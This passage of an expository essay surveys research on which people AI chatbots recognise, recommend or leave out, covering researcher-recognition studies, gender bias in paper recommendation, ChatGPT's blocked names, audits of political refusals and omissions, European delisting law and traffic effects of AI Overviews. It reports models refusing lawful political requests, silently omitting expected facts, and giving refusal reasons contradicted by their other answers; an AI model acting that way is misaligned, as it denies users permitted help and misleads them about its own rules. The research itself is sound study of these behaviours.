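A model's list of experts depends on both which people it has information about and which of them it names. Two studies examined only the first factor, by giving the model a researcher's name and checking what it could add without searching the web.

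Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models for the coauthors of 1,596 researchers in ten disciplines and eight regions. Half were in the top quarter for citations in their group, and half in the bottom quarter. The score, calculated against both OpenAlex and Google Scholar, is the share of a researcher's known coauthors whose surnames the model produced, allowing for differences in spelling.

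| Model | OpenAlex, highly cited | OpenAlex, little cited | Google Scholar, highly cited | Google Scholar, little cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

All three models did better with highly cited researchers, often by a factor of about two. Kalhor and Mashhadi attribute this to reference lists, because each citation of a paper repeats its authors' names together in text that a model may learn from. The largest model, DeepSeek R1, did best with highly cited researchers but no better than Mixtral with little-cited ones, so a larger model may retain more information about well-known researchers but not much more about others.

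The high scores against OpenAlex partly reflect a lenient test. OpenAlex lists an average of 172 coauthors per researcher, compared with 15 in Google Scholar, and the matching rule accepted surnames that were only loosely similar. Wrong guesses could therefore easily be counted as right, especially for researchers with hundreds of coauthors. With a much stricter rule, DeepSeek R1's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, but the ratio between them grew, so loose matching does not explain the advantage of highly cited researchers.

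The comparison with Google Scholar showed some exceptions to the pattern. DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral showed no significant difference between highly cited and little-cited researchers in clinical medicine, nor did DeepSeek R1 for sub-Saharan Africa or Mixtral for North Africa. In the comparison with OpenAlex, both models favoured highly cited researchers in every discipline and region, so these exceptions may depend on the database. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data may be more balanced in such areas, but a small gap can also mean that a model performs poorly even for highly cited researchers.

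*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, July 2026) introduced a score called NameRank. Li and Shi asked 36 models what they knew about each of 4,685 people, tools, companies and other subjects, giving a short description of each, such as a person's job and field. A model recognised a subject if it stated a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed from the description. NameRank is the share of models that did so. Invented people scored close to zero, so the method rarely counts a guess as knowledge.

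Ordinary working researchers had an average score of 0.40, meaning that about 14 of the 36 models recognised a typical one. Citations explained only about a fifth of the differences in score among 603 researchers, and so did the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each). An auditor who adjusts only for citations will therefore miss much of a model's popularity bias.

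Some of the rest depends on where a researcher works. Computer scientists at MIT averaged 0.79, and those at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than those with similar citation counts at the University of California's San Diego and Irvine campuses. Computer science faculty in the United States averaged 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India, but this comparison did not control for citations. Li and Shi think the cause is the amount of English-language text about people at each place, such as newsletters and podcasts. Among computer science faculty, men scored 0.085 higher than women, with gender inferred from names.

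Models often have more knowledge of a piece of work than of the person behind it. The training method DPO scored 0.92, while Rafael Rafailov, who introduced it, scored 0.61. The people listed as authors on the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's technical description of that model, averaged 0.09. Li and Shi also found that answers about a tool frequently left out its maker. Such an answer is complete as an account of the tool, but it gives no name to a reader looking for experts.

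A language model graded the answers, and it could credit facts from its training as well as those on a prepared sheet. This may give famous people a small advantage, since the model can confirm more about them. Li and Shi repeated the grading with models from two other companies, and the groups ranked in the same order.

Asking a model how well it knows someone is a poor substitute for such a test. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better, the answers followed how widely the names were recognised across all the models and had almost no relation to the individual model's own record. The organiser should therefore be wary of a chatbot's claim to know her field well.

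Recognition is usually necessary for getting onto a list, but it isn't enough. As the Oasis example showed, a model can answer questions about a name and still fail to produce that name when the question is reversed. A physicist with a NameRank near zero will seldom appear on a list of experts unless the system finds her through search, but even a score of 0.9 may not get her onto most lists.

### A study that found no significant bias

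*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) seems to contradict the physics audits. Tian, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 scholars in each of four areas of AI research, such as deep learning. They found no significant difference in gender, race or country between these scholars and what they call the "real situation".

The two groups of researchers defined the real population differently. Barolo and colleagues compared the names the models gave with everyone who had published in APS journals, including people with a single paper. Tian and colleagues compared them with 50 important scholars in each area, whom they chose by citations and then screened by hand. If a bias had affected who became highly cited, Tian and colleagues' baseline would include it, and a model that copied it would look unbiased.

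Suppose that scholars in the United States make up 30 percent of everyone in a field, 50 percent of its most cited members and 55 percent of a chatbot's list. Dividing the share on the list by the share in the field gives

55 / 30 = 1.83,

which is the product of two steps:

(50 / 30) × (55 / 50) = 1.67 × 1.10.

The factor of 1.67 is an existing inequality that the chatbot reproduced, and the factor of 1.10 is what the chatbot added. An auditor who compares the list with the whole field would correctly report that American scholars are overrepresented by a factor of 1.83. One who compares it with the most cited scholars would also be correct in reporting an excess of only 10 percent, and would probably call it insignificant in a sample of 50.

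Small samples can also hide larger differences. If 40 of 50 leading scholars are men and a chatbot's list has 45 men out of 50, a standard chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.16, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Tian and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with either no bias or a moderate one. They also tested different models in a different discipline, so the baseline may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

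### Reproducing an inequality and enlarging it

The right baseline depends on the question. An organiser who asks for leading experts should expect a list that resembles them, so the comparison by Tian and colleagues is closer to what she wants. If she asks for people who work on a subject, or for early-career physicists, the list should resemble that larger group rather than the most cited scholars.

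A list that matches the most cited scholars may still be unfair, because citations are an imperfect measure of merit. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research in which scholars from leading countries received more citations than others who did similar work. A chatbot that copied the citation ranking exactly would not increase this bias, but it would pass it on to everyone who used the list.

By this standard, the physics audits mostly show inequality relative to the whole field, but not how much of it the models added. For example, Asian physicists made up a smaller share of the physicists named than of APS authors, but Barolo and colleagues did not report whether they were also a smaller share of the most cited physicists. An auditor could check by comparing the physicists a model named with others who had similar citation counts, fields and career lengths. If Asian physicists were still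 named less often than their matches, the model would have added to the difference.

Of these studies, Li and Shi's comparison of universities comes closest to testing whether models treat equally accomplished scholars differently. At similar numbers of citations, models recognised faculty at MIT and Berkeley more often. This does not prove unequal treatment, because the faculty may have differed in other ways, such as having written widely used software. Li and Shi also measured whether models recognised scholars, not whether they recommended them.

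### Papers that models recommend from memory

Tian and colleagues also asked the three models for 50 important papers in each area. Claude did best, with a precision of 20 percent and a recall of 24 percent against the list of important papers. ChatGPT reached 15 and 17 percent, and GLM 3 and 4 percent. These scores depend heavily on the reference set. Tian and colleagues counted a real paper as false if it had fewer than 100 citations, so a model lost points for suggesting a good but little-known paper.

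The choice of baseline also affects how popular the recommended papers appear. The papers the models recommended had fewer citations on average than those on the experts' list, and Tian and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that models favour highly cited papers, although their abstract states the opposite. But they had chosen the experts' list partly by citation count, so almost any other list would have looked less popular by comparison.

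*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues that used a more ordinary standard, the papers researchers usually cite. They had models generate reference lists for recent articles and found a strong preference for highly cited papers, as well as for recent ones and those in prestigious venues. The models could well have the same habits in both studies, since their choices are more popular than what researchers usually cite but less popular than the 50 most important papers in a field.

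The findings on the age of papers are less consistent. Tian and colleagues found a bias toward recent papers in most of the areas they studied, but they cite an earlier study by Petiska in which ChatGPT favored older papers in environmental science.

### Changing only the author's name

In an open request, a paper by a man and a paper by a woman differ in many ways besides the author. He removed these differences by giving the model a list of papers to choose from and changing only the authors' names.

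He took 660 articles from 22 fields, all published after the models' training data ended. For each article, he gave the model the title, the abstract and a list of 20, 30 or 48 papers that the article had cited, and asked it to pick the ten most relevant. He replaced every paper's real authors with invented ones who had clearly male or clearly female English names.

To keep the comparison fair, He rotated the names. For example, a list of 20 papers, five of them with female authors, would have four versions, each with female names on a different five papers. Every paper then appeared once with female authors and three times with male ones, always in the same position and with the same abstract. If the model chose the papers more often under male names, the difference could not come from their content.

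The selection rate ratio compares a group's share of the chosen papers with its share of the list. Suppose women wrote 6 of 30 papers, or 20 percent, and the model picks one paper by women among its ten. The ratio is

(1 / 10) / (6 / 30) = 0.5,

so papers by women were chosen half as often as expected. A ratio of 1 means that the model ignored gender or that its preferences cancelled out.

GPT-4o favoured male authors whenever the list had more papers by one gender than by the other. When men were the minority, it chose their papers at a higher rate than it chose women's papers when women were the minority. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku did not consistently prefer men. When the list had equal numbers of papers by men and women, none of the four models showed a significant preference.

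He also found a preference for whichever gender was more common on the list. When men were the majority on lists of at least 30 papers, every model except GPT-4o mini chose men's papers more often than expected. When women were the majority, the models chose women's papers roughly in proportion to their share of the list, with a slight preference for them in some cases. Since men are the majority in many fields, both preferences would usually work against women.

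These experiments show enlargement more directly than the audits of physicists do, because the abstracts were the same and the difference had to come from the model's response to the names. He found less bias in the social sciences than in other fields. Instructions in the prompt reduced the bias only modestly, and the bias grew with the length of the list. A real literature search can return far more than 48 papers, and it is unknown whether the bias keeps growing at that scale.

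A developer could remove this effect by hiding the authors' names from the model that ranks the papers, because the four versions of He's list would then be identical. The tool could still give the model other information that may be related to an author's standing, such as the journal or the number of citations. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (September 2026) describes an experiment that varies signals of authority while keeping a paper's content fixed.

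### From a supplied list to an open search

An experiment with a supplied list can isolate a cause because the experimenter controls everything the model sees, but it covers only the last stage, when the model chooses from the list. Every paper on He's lists was relevant enough for the article to cite, and every one reached the model. In an open search, a paper can drop out at any earlier stage, from training to ranking.

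The invented names also remove the effect of an author's reputation. A real author may appear in thousands of other texts that a model was trained on, which could help or hurt her paper. Real papers often have both men and women among their authors, while the papers in He's study had only men or only women.

Suppose that women wrote 30 percent of the relevant papers on a subject, 20 percent of the papers the search finds, and 18 percent of those the model finally recommends. An experiment on the final choice would detect only the fall from 20 to 18 percent, a reduction of one tenth. The full fall from 30 to 18 percent is a reduction of two fifths, and most of it happened before the model compared any papers. An audit of only the finished list could also miss bias in the final choice. If women wrote a larger share of the papers the search found than of the papers in the field, a final choice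 biased against them could bring their share back down to match the field exactly.

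## Names and facts left out on purpose

Most of the losses that the audits above measured were unintentional, but an operator can also deliberately stop its system from mentioning a person or fact. At the start of December 2024, users noticed that the name David Mayer made ChatGPT break down. According to 404 Media, if they typed the name anywhere in a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response and ended the chat. Asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result.

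### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Users soon found five more such names: the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the CNBC anchor David Faber, and the Italian lawyer Guido Scorza. OpenAI said it was working on a fix, and less than a day later ChatGPT could discuss David Mayer again. The other five names still caused errors, and ZME Science could only guess why.

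Legal complaints are the most likely reason for the blocks. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. Hood threatened to sue, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false claim. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, a reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after the threat, a year and a half before it made the news. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that the chatbot first defamed him and then deleted him, and that the error lasted for more than a year. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and ethics at Oxford, also speculated in a Deccan Herald article that legal risk might explain some of the blocks.

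The filter worked only in ChatGPT's own apps. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it did not affect developers who used OpenAI's API (Willison (2024)). An auditor who tested the models through the API would have found nothing unusual. The reports are now two years old, and OpenAI may have since lifted some or all of the remaining blocks.

ChatGPT also stopped with an error message when it was about to write one of the names itself. Users could see that something had gone wrong, but not why. For example, someone who asked for leading scholars of internet law could have lost the whole answer because Zittrain belonged in it.

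### What a name filter removes

A provider can reliably prevent false statements about a person by never mentioning them, but this also removes true ones. In Hood's case, a block that stopped ChatGPT from calling him a criminal also stopped it from explaining that he had exposed the crime.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. Turley describes David Mayer as an English professor, but 404 Media found it unclear which David Mayer the block concerned. Whichever one was meant, ChatGPT would not discuss anyone with that name.

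An example with invented numbers shows how much a name filter can remove. Suppose four people share a name, ChatGPT receives 250 questions about each, and 10 percent of its answers about one of them contain a false accusation. Blocking the name prevents those 25 harmful answers, but it also removes the other 225 answers about that person and all 750 about the other three.

A narrower filter would be better, but OpenAI has said it is hard to build. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a public figure who wanted ChatGPT to correct or delete a false personal detail. According to The Decoder, OpenAI refused because it could not correct the detail without interfering with how it filtered everything else about the person. A lawyer for noyb replied that technology has to follow the law.

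### Refusals and omissions about political figures

Case reports show that filters exist but not how often models withhold information. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* for 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and other political figures. They tested 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, counting Google's Gemini with and without its default safety filters as two models. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and the person's name, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, and collected 156,486 answers.

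Noels and colleagues distinguish "hard censorship," in which the model refuses to answer, from "soft censorship," in which it answers but leaves out something important. Soft censorship is a form of silent omission. They use the word "censorship" even when they cannot tell whether anyone intended it.

Overall, the models refused 3.3 percent of the requests. The table gives the refusal rate for nine of the models. A dash means the model did not support the language.

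| Model | Arabic | Chinese | English | French | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat (Russia) | – | – | 7.5 | – | 33.5 | – |
| YandexGPT (Russia) | – | – | 11.6 | 14.6 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen (China) | 11.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wenxiaoyan (China) | – | 1.3 | 5.8 | – | – | – |
| Gemini, default filters (US) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
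| GPT-4o (US) | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude (US) | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral (France) | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The two Russian models refused most often, especially in Russian. Noels and colleagues suggest that the models' makers designed the restrictions for a domestic audience. The Chinese models do not fit this pattern, since Qwen and DeepSeek refused more often in Arabic than in Chinese.

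Several models most often refused requests about people from their developer's home country. DeepSeek refused 5.8 percent of requests about people born in China and at most 1.3 percent for any other region. Gemini with its default filters refused 8 percent for people born in the United States but only about 1 percent for those born in China or Russia. GigaChat refused 38 percent for people born in Russia, but it also refused 29 percent for those born in Africa, so domestic politics does not explain all of its refusals.

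The wording of a refusal gives some evidence of what produced it. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals used the same wording for different people, which suggests that a separate filter replaced the model's answer with a stock reply. Refusals with varied wording probably came from the model itself.

### How the study decided that something was missing

Noels and colleagues used the models' own answers to decide what a description of each person should include. They had a language model check whether each description portrayed the person as committing or fighting any of 14 internationally banned crimes, such as genocide and corruption. It made similar checks for human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80 percent of the models with a valid description of a person mentioned a particular accusation or item of praise, the researchers counted an omission for any model that left it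 out.

In the English answers, there was such agreement on at least one crime for 641 people. The published rates imply that Wenxiaoyan left out an expected accusation for about 18 percent of them, and each of the other models for 6 to 10 percent. Wenxiaoyan never refused to discuss anyone born in China, but it left out an expected accusation for three of the nine people in that group. Counting only refusals would have made it look entirely open about Chinese figures. GPT-4o left out an expected accusation for 11 of the 47 people born in Russia, compared with 4 for GigaChat, so the politics of a model's home country do not fully explain its omissions.

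The 80 percent rule cannot detect an omission that many models share. With 14 valid descriptions, the method expects an accusation to appear only if at least 12 models mention it. If two models leave it out, the method records two omissions, but if five do, only 64 percent mention it and the method records none. Most of the models were Western, so the rule may also treat a Western view of a person as complete.

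The study concludes that models usually either refuse or omit, and rarely do both. Its method may have contributed to this result. A model could not omit anything about a person it refused to discuss, but judging by the published percentages, that person still seems to have counted in the total. If so, frequent refusals lowered a model's measured omission rate.

### What can look like censorship

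Short answers tend to leave out more. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT, which Noels and colleagues single out for high omission rates, gave answers less than half as long as DeepSeek's. But length does not explain all the omissions, since Claude omitted expected accusations only about half as often as Wenxiaoyan, although its answers were slightly shorter.

Some apparent refusals had innocent causes. When the researchers asked Gemini about Michael Collins, it replied that the name belonged to both an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the judge counted this as a refusal. Mistral refused to describe "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci. A model may also truthfully answer that it has no information about someone. Other refusals look more like the result of a rule. For example, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer a question about the Chinese dissident and Nobel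 laureate Liu Xiaobo.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, compares the reasoning that the model writes before it answers with the answer itself. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, ignorance cannot explain the omission. But the model may have had a good reason to leave the fact out, and the method cannot detect omitted facts that never appear in the reasoning.

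Researchers also have to distinguish refusals caused by political restrictions from those caused by ordinary safety rules. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) removes the political content from a request and tests whether the model still refuses. If the model complies, the political content probably caused the original refusal.

### Tests published in 2026

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused 10 to 60 percent of the questions, and the five others refused at most 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when refusals were excluded. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign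 websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law."

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data could explain the difference. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which fits that explanation, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, which shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. They think government rules are an important cause, though they acknowledge that their comparison cannot prove it. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, and the newest from 2025.

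Newer models still treat politics differently from country to country. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the cities and the name of the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the task was identical. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

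American models can reproduce such restrictions too. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American and Chinese companies to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It sent the requests from Australia. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech, compared with 14 percent for countries that permit it. The board could not determine whether the difference came from training data, deliberate rules or both.

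Even an open refusal can mislead users about the rule behind it. Some models refused requests about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince on the grounds that they never criticised named leaders, but the same models wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles.

These newer tests count how often models refuse requests for help. They do not repeat Noels and colleagues' count of omissions, so it is unclear how much 2026 models leave out when they do answer.

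### Delisting in European search

Search engines have removed information about people by rule for much longer. In May 2014, in a case about Google in Spain, the European Court of Justice decided that people can ask a search company to remove pages from the results for their name. The company has to consider whether the information is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, and whether the public still has an interest in finding it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, now contains a similar right to erasure.

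Anyone with a connection to a European country, such as citizenship or residence, can ask Google to delist a page about them, but companies generally cannot. Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* explains that reviewers consider the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and where it comes from. They are more likely to delist a page about an architect's private life than one that criticises her buildings.

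Delisting is much narrower than ChatGPT's name filter. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* gives the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris. If Google delists it, the article disappears from searches for his name but can still appear in a search for "trip to paris". Google delists the page for name searches on all its European sites. On its other sites, including google.com, it hides the page only from people who search for the name from the applicant's country.

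If a physicist gets an old article delisted, a conference organiser looking for experts in her field can still find her, and may miss the article only when searching for her by name. Under ChatGPT's filter, she could not appear in any answer.

In an older submission to European regulators, Google counted almost 900,000 requests to remove pages from its search results. The requests covered nearly 3.5 million pages, and Google said it had delisted 46 percent of them, about 1.6 million. More recently, Polskie Radio reported that Google approves about half of the requests from Poland. Private individuals make more than 90 percent of those requests, but companies, public institutions and politicians are using the procedure more.

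### What searchers and publishers learn

Google first considered marking searches from which it had removed results, as it did when it removed links to pirated films and music. Regulators objected that a mark would reveal who had asked for a removal. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Show A Right To Be Forgotten Removal Notice*, Google instead put a general notice under most searches for a person's name, stating that it may have removed some results.

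This notice appears whether or not Google has removed anything, so it gives the searcher almost no information about a particular person. It resembles the SEC's reply that it would neither confirm nor deny having records. Search Engine Land's *Why Everyone In The EU May Look Like They've Made A…* points out that a specific notice would have been risky in 2014 because a searcher could have repeated the search on google.com, where Google did not yet hide the pages, and found what was missing. Google began to close this gap in early 2016 by using the searcher's location, according to Inforrm (2017).

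Publishers used to learn more about what was left out. In August 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that Google had removed more than 50 links to Wikimedia sites. Search Engine Watch's *Wikimedia Blames 'Right to Be Forgotten' for Missing Links* reports that the foundation knew this only because Google had sent it notices.

Those notices are now much less useful. After a decision by Sweden's data protection authority took effect in December 2023, Google stopped listing the affected pages in them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices*. A publisher may still ask Google to reconsider, but that is hard to do without knowing which page Google removed.

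### Erasure and correction in chatbots

A search engine can delist a false page without deciding what is true, but a chatbot writes its own sentences, so the person concerned may want a false one corrected, not just removed. The GDPR includes a right to have inaccurate data corrected as well as a right to erasure. ITPro's *ChatGPT needs 'right to be forgotten' tools to survive, Italian regulators demand* reported that Italy's regulator demanded in 2023 that OpenAI offer people ways to use both rights.

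OpenAI now accepts removal requests from anyone, with or without a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* tells applicants to send proof of identity, links to the chats and detailed reasons. The company weighs much the same factors as Google, including whether users need the information to judge someone's professional expertise. If it agrees, it keeps the information out of ChatGPT's answers, but search engines and other websites are unaffected. The page doesn't mention notifying users who later ask about the person that information has been removed.

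OpenAI says it cannot investigate disputed facts, and Google says it is poorly placed to judge whether claims are true. Leaving a claim out is easier for such companies than correcting it, because only a correction requires them to establish what happened.

European regulators have not yet settled how far these rights extend to chatbots. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator that ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the convicted murderer of two of his children, alongside details that resembled his real life. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the case was with Ireland's regulator by October 2026. Jansen argues that a false statement counts as personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. If regulators accepted this distinction, a person's rights would depend partly on how a reader understands the answer.

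Two other developments in 2026 affect chatbots less directly. In February the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published a report on organisations in general, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). According to the Irish regulator (DPC, 2026), 32 authorities took part and found problems at some organisations.

On 31 August ChatGPT became the first chatbot subject to the EU's stricter rules for very large online services, according to Digital Journal's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The European Commission classed it as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply, according to Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026). The classification is under the Digital Services Act, not the GDPR, so it does not by itself give people a right to be delisted from ChatGPT's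 answers.

### Quiet removal or a visible notice

The argument for quiet removal is strongest for private people. If an employer searched for an applicant and saw a notice that Google had removed something, the employer would know that the applicant had requested the removal and might assume the worst. The page may only have contained her home address, her medical history or an accusation that a court had found to be false. The notice would then do some of the harm that the removal was meant to prevent. A detailed explanation of a safety filter can also help people get around it, much as Granka feared that published ranking formulas would help spammers.

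ChatGPT's error messages drew more attention to the names than a silent filter would have. They also explained nothing, which left more room for theories, and 404 Media counted five discussions of "David Mayer" on a conspiracy forum.

The argument for a notice is that people treat silence as evidence. If a chatbot leaves out a politician's conviction, a voter may conclude that there was none. Publishers also need to know about a removal before they can challenge it, which matters more as politicians and companies request more removals. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. The case for a notice is much stronger when a government forbids criticism of itself, because secrecy then usually protects no private person.

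Whether a notice of an omission exposes a private person depends largely on what the user asked. If the user asked about someone by name, the notice reveals that information about that person has been removed. But if the organiser asked for physicists and the chatbot told her that it had withheld one name for legal reasons, she would learn that the list was incomplete but not who was missing. In a very small field, she might still be able to guess.

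## Measured effects on those left out

A physicist whom a chatbot leaves out may lose an invitation, and her papers may lose readers. Comparing scholars whom chatbots name with those they omit cannot show whether this happens, because chatbots mostly name well-known scholars, who would get more invitations anyway. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomize what an intermediary includes. Comparisons of traffic before and after a change are weaker because something else may have changed at the same time, and a single case can only illustrate an effect. The clearest experiments on inclusion concern Wikipedia, which was an intermediary between readers and original sources long before chatbots were.

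### Adding pages to Wikipedia at random

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, had doctoral students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. In January 2015 they published a random half and withheld the rest (Zastrow 2017). The withheld articles served as a control, showing how much chemists would have written about such topics without Wikipedia. They found that ideas from the published articles later appeared more in the scientific literature than ideas from the withheld ones.

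The experiment covered one field and only 43 topics, so a few unusual topics could have shifted the result. It also measured the use of ideas rather than credit for them. Many universities warn students against citing Wikipedia, and a chemist who learned something there may well have cited another source or none.

A similar experiment on judges did measure citations. Wiki Education's *Randomized controlled experiments hint at Wikipedia's huge real-world impact* (2022) discusses it alongside the work on chemists. Thompson and several legal scholars prepared about 150 articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions and again published a random half. Decisions with a published article received over 20 percent more citations in later judgments than those without one, though both groups were equally available in law libraries and databases.

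Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2023), in *Wikipedia Matters*, tested whether such effects reach the general public. They picked small Spanish cities at random and expanded the cities' pages in German, Italian and other editions of Wikipedia. The additions were mostly translated from the Spanish pages and included paragraphs on local history and attractions and a few good photographs, according to The Independent's *Updating cities' Wikipedia pages could boost tourism by 'billions of euros'*. In a working-paper version, they estimated a 9 percent increase in overnight visits during the tourist season. Most of the gain came from pages that had been short and incomplete.

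The "billions" in the newspaper's headline come from extending the result to many more cities, which is doubtful. A tourist who chooses one Spanish town after reading about it may have skipped another, so if every town improved its page, much of the gain could cancel out. Similarly, if the missing physicist loses one of eight speaking places at a conference because of an omission, someone else gets it, although the panel may be worse.

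These experiments are a fairly direct measure of the loss from being left out, since the only planned difference between the two groups was whether the material appeared. But their results don't transfer neatly to AI answers, because a Wikipedia article gives every reader the same several paragraphs for years, while a chatbot may give a physicist half a line in one answer and leave her out of the next.

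### Donna Strickland

When Donna Strickland won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics on 2 October 2018, Wikipedia had no article about her. A volunteer editor had rejected a draft in May because its sources did not show that she was notable enough. Gérard Mourou, who shared the prize with her for the same work on laser pulses, already had an article. Editors published one about Strickland within hours of the announcement.

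The case shows that an intermediary can leave out someone whose work specialists rank among the best in the world, but it does not show that the omission harmed her. The Nobel committee relies on nominations from experts and found her anyway. Reporters noticed that she was still an associate professor, but she explained that she had never applied for promotion, so her rank is not evidence that a low profile held her back.

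The missing article may have resulted from earlier neglect more than it caused later neglect. Wikipedia requires independent coverage of a person before it accepts an article about her, so its editors are likely to leave out a physicist whom journalists have ignored.

### Clicks with and without AI Overviews

Experiments on AI answers have mostly measured visits to websites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 people in the United States to keep an extension in their desktop browsers for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up for one random group, left Google unchanged for a second, and sent every search by a third to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

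Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search when they saw the overview and 0.61 times when the extension removed it, so the overviews cut clicks by 38 percent. A June 2026 revision changed the figure to 39.8 percent, according to PPC Land. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times), which supports the conclusion that the overviews caused the difference.

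Over all searches, with and without overviews, the effect was smaller.

| | Ordinary Google | Overviews removed | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches without such a click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The fall from 0.64 to 0.52 is about 19 percent, so a website whose visitors arrive through a typical mix of searches would lose about a fifth of its clicks from Google. It would lose more if Google showed overviews more often.

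Almost all of the loss came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page. In those searches, the first ordinary result received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, and the second received 0.04 instead of 0.09. Results from the seventh place down received hardly any clicks in either group. In absolute terms, the pages that lost the most clicks were those that already ranked near the top.

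A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues (August 2026), found effects in the same direction among 1,100 people. Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points, and an AI Mode-only version of Google lowered it by 18.8 points (Lazuk, *Examining New Research*, 2026). Both changes were 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The results for AI Mode may differ because many of Agarwal and Sen's participants dropped out of the AI Mode group or installed tools to get around it. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, which makes a click more likely. Wang and colleagues tested AI Mode for only a week (Dobler, *Studie*, 2026), so people may not have had time to get used to it.

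Other evidence on traffic is weaker because nobody assigned the AI answers at random. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers presumably did not see overviews at the time. Xu and colleagues give the estimated traffic loss for the English articles as about 15 percent. Anything else that affected only English readers in those months could have distorted the estimate.

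*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records to study ChatGPT's search feature. Wider access to the feature reduced traditional searches by 9.4 percent, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT sent a smaller share of its visitors to ad-supported websites than Google did, and a larger share to nonprofit and subscription sites.

Publishers report much larger losses. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89 percent in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That figure is the worst case, and the company was asking the regulator to act.

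### What users gained

Readers lose nothing by clicking less if they already have what they need, which researchers call "good abandonment". If overviews save people time, that benefit might justify the publishers' loss.

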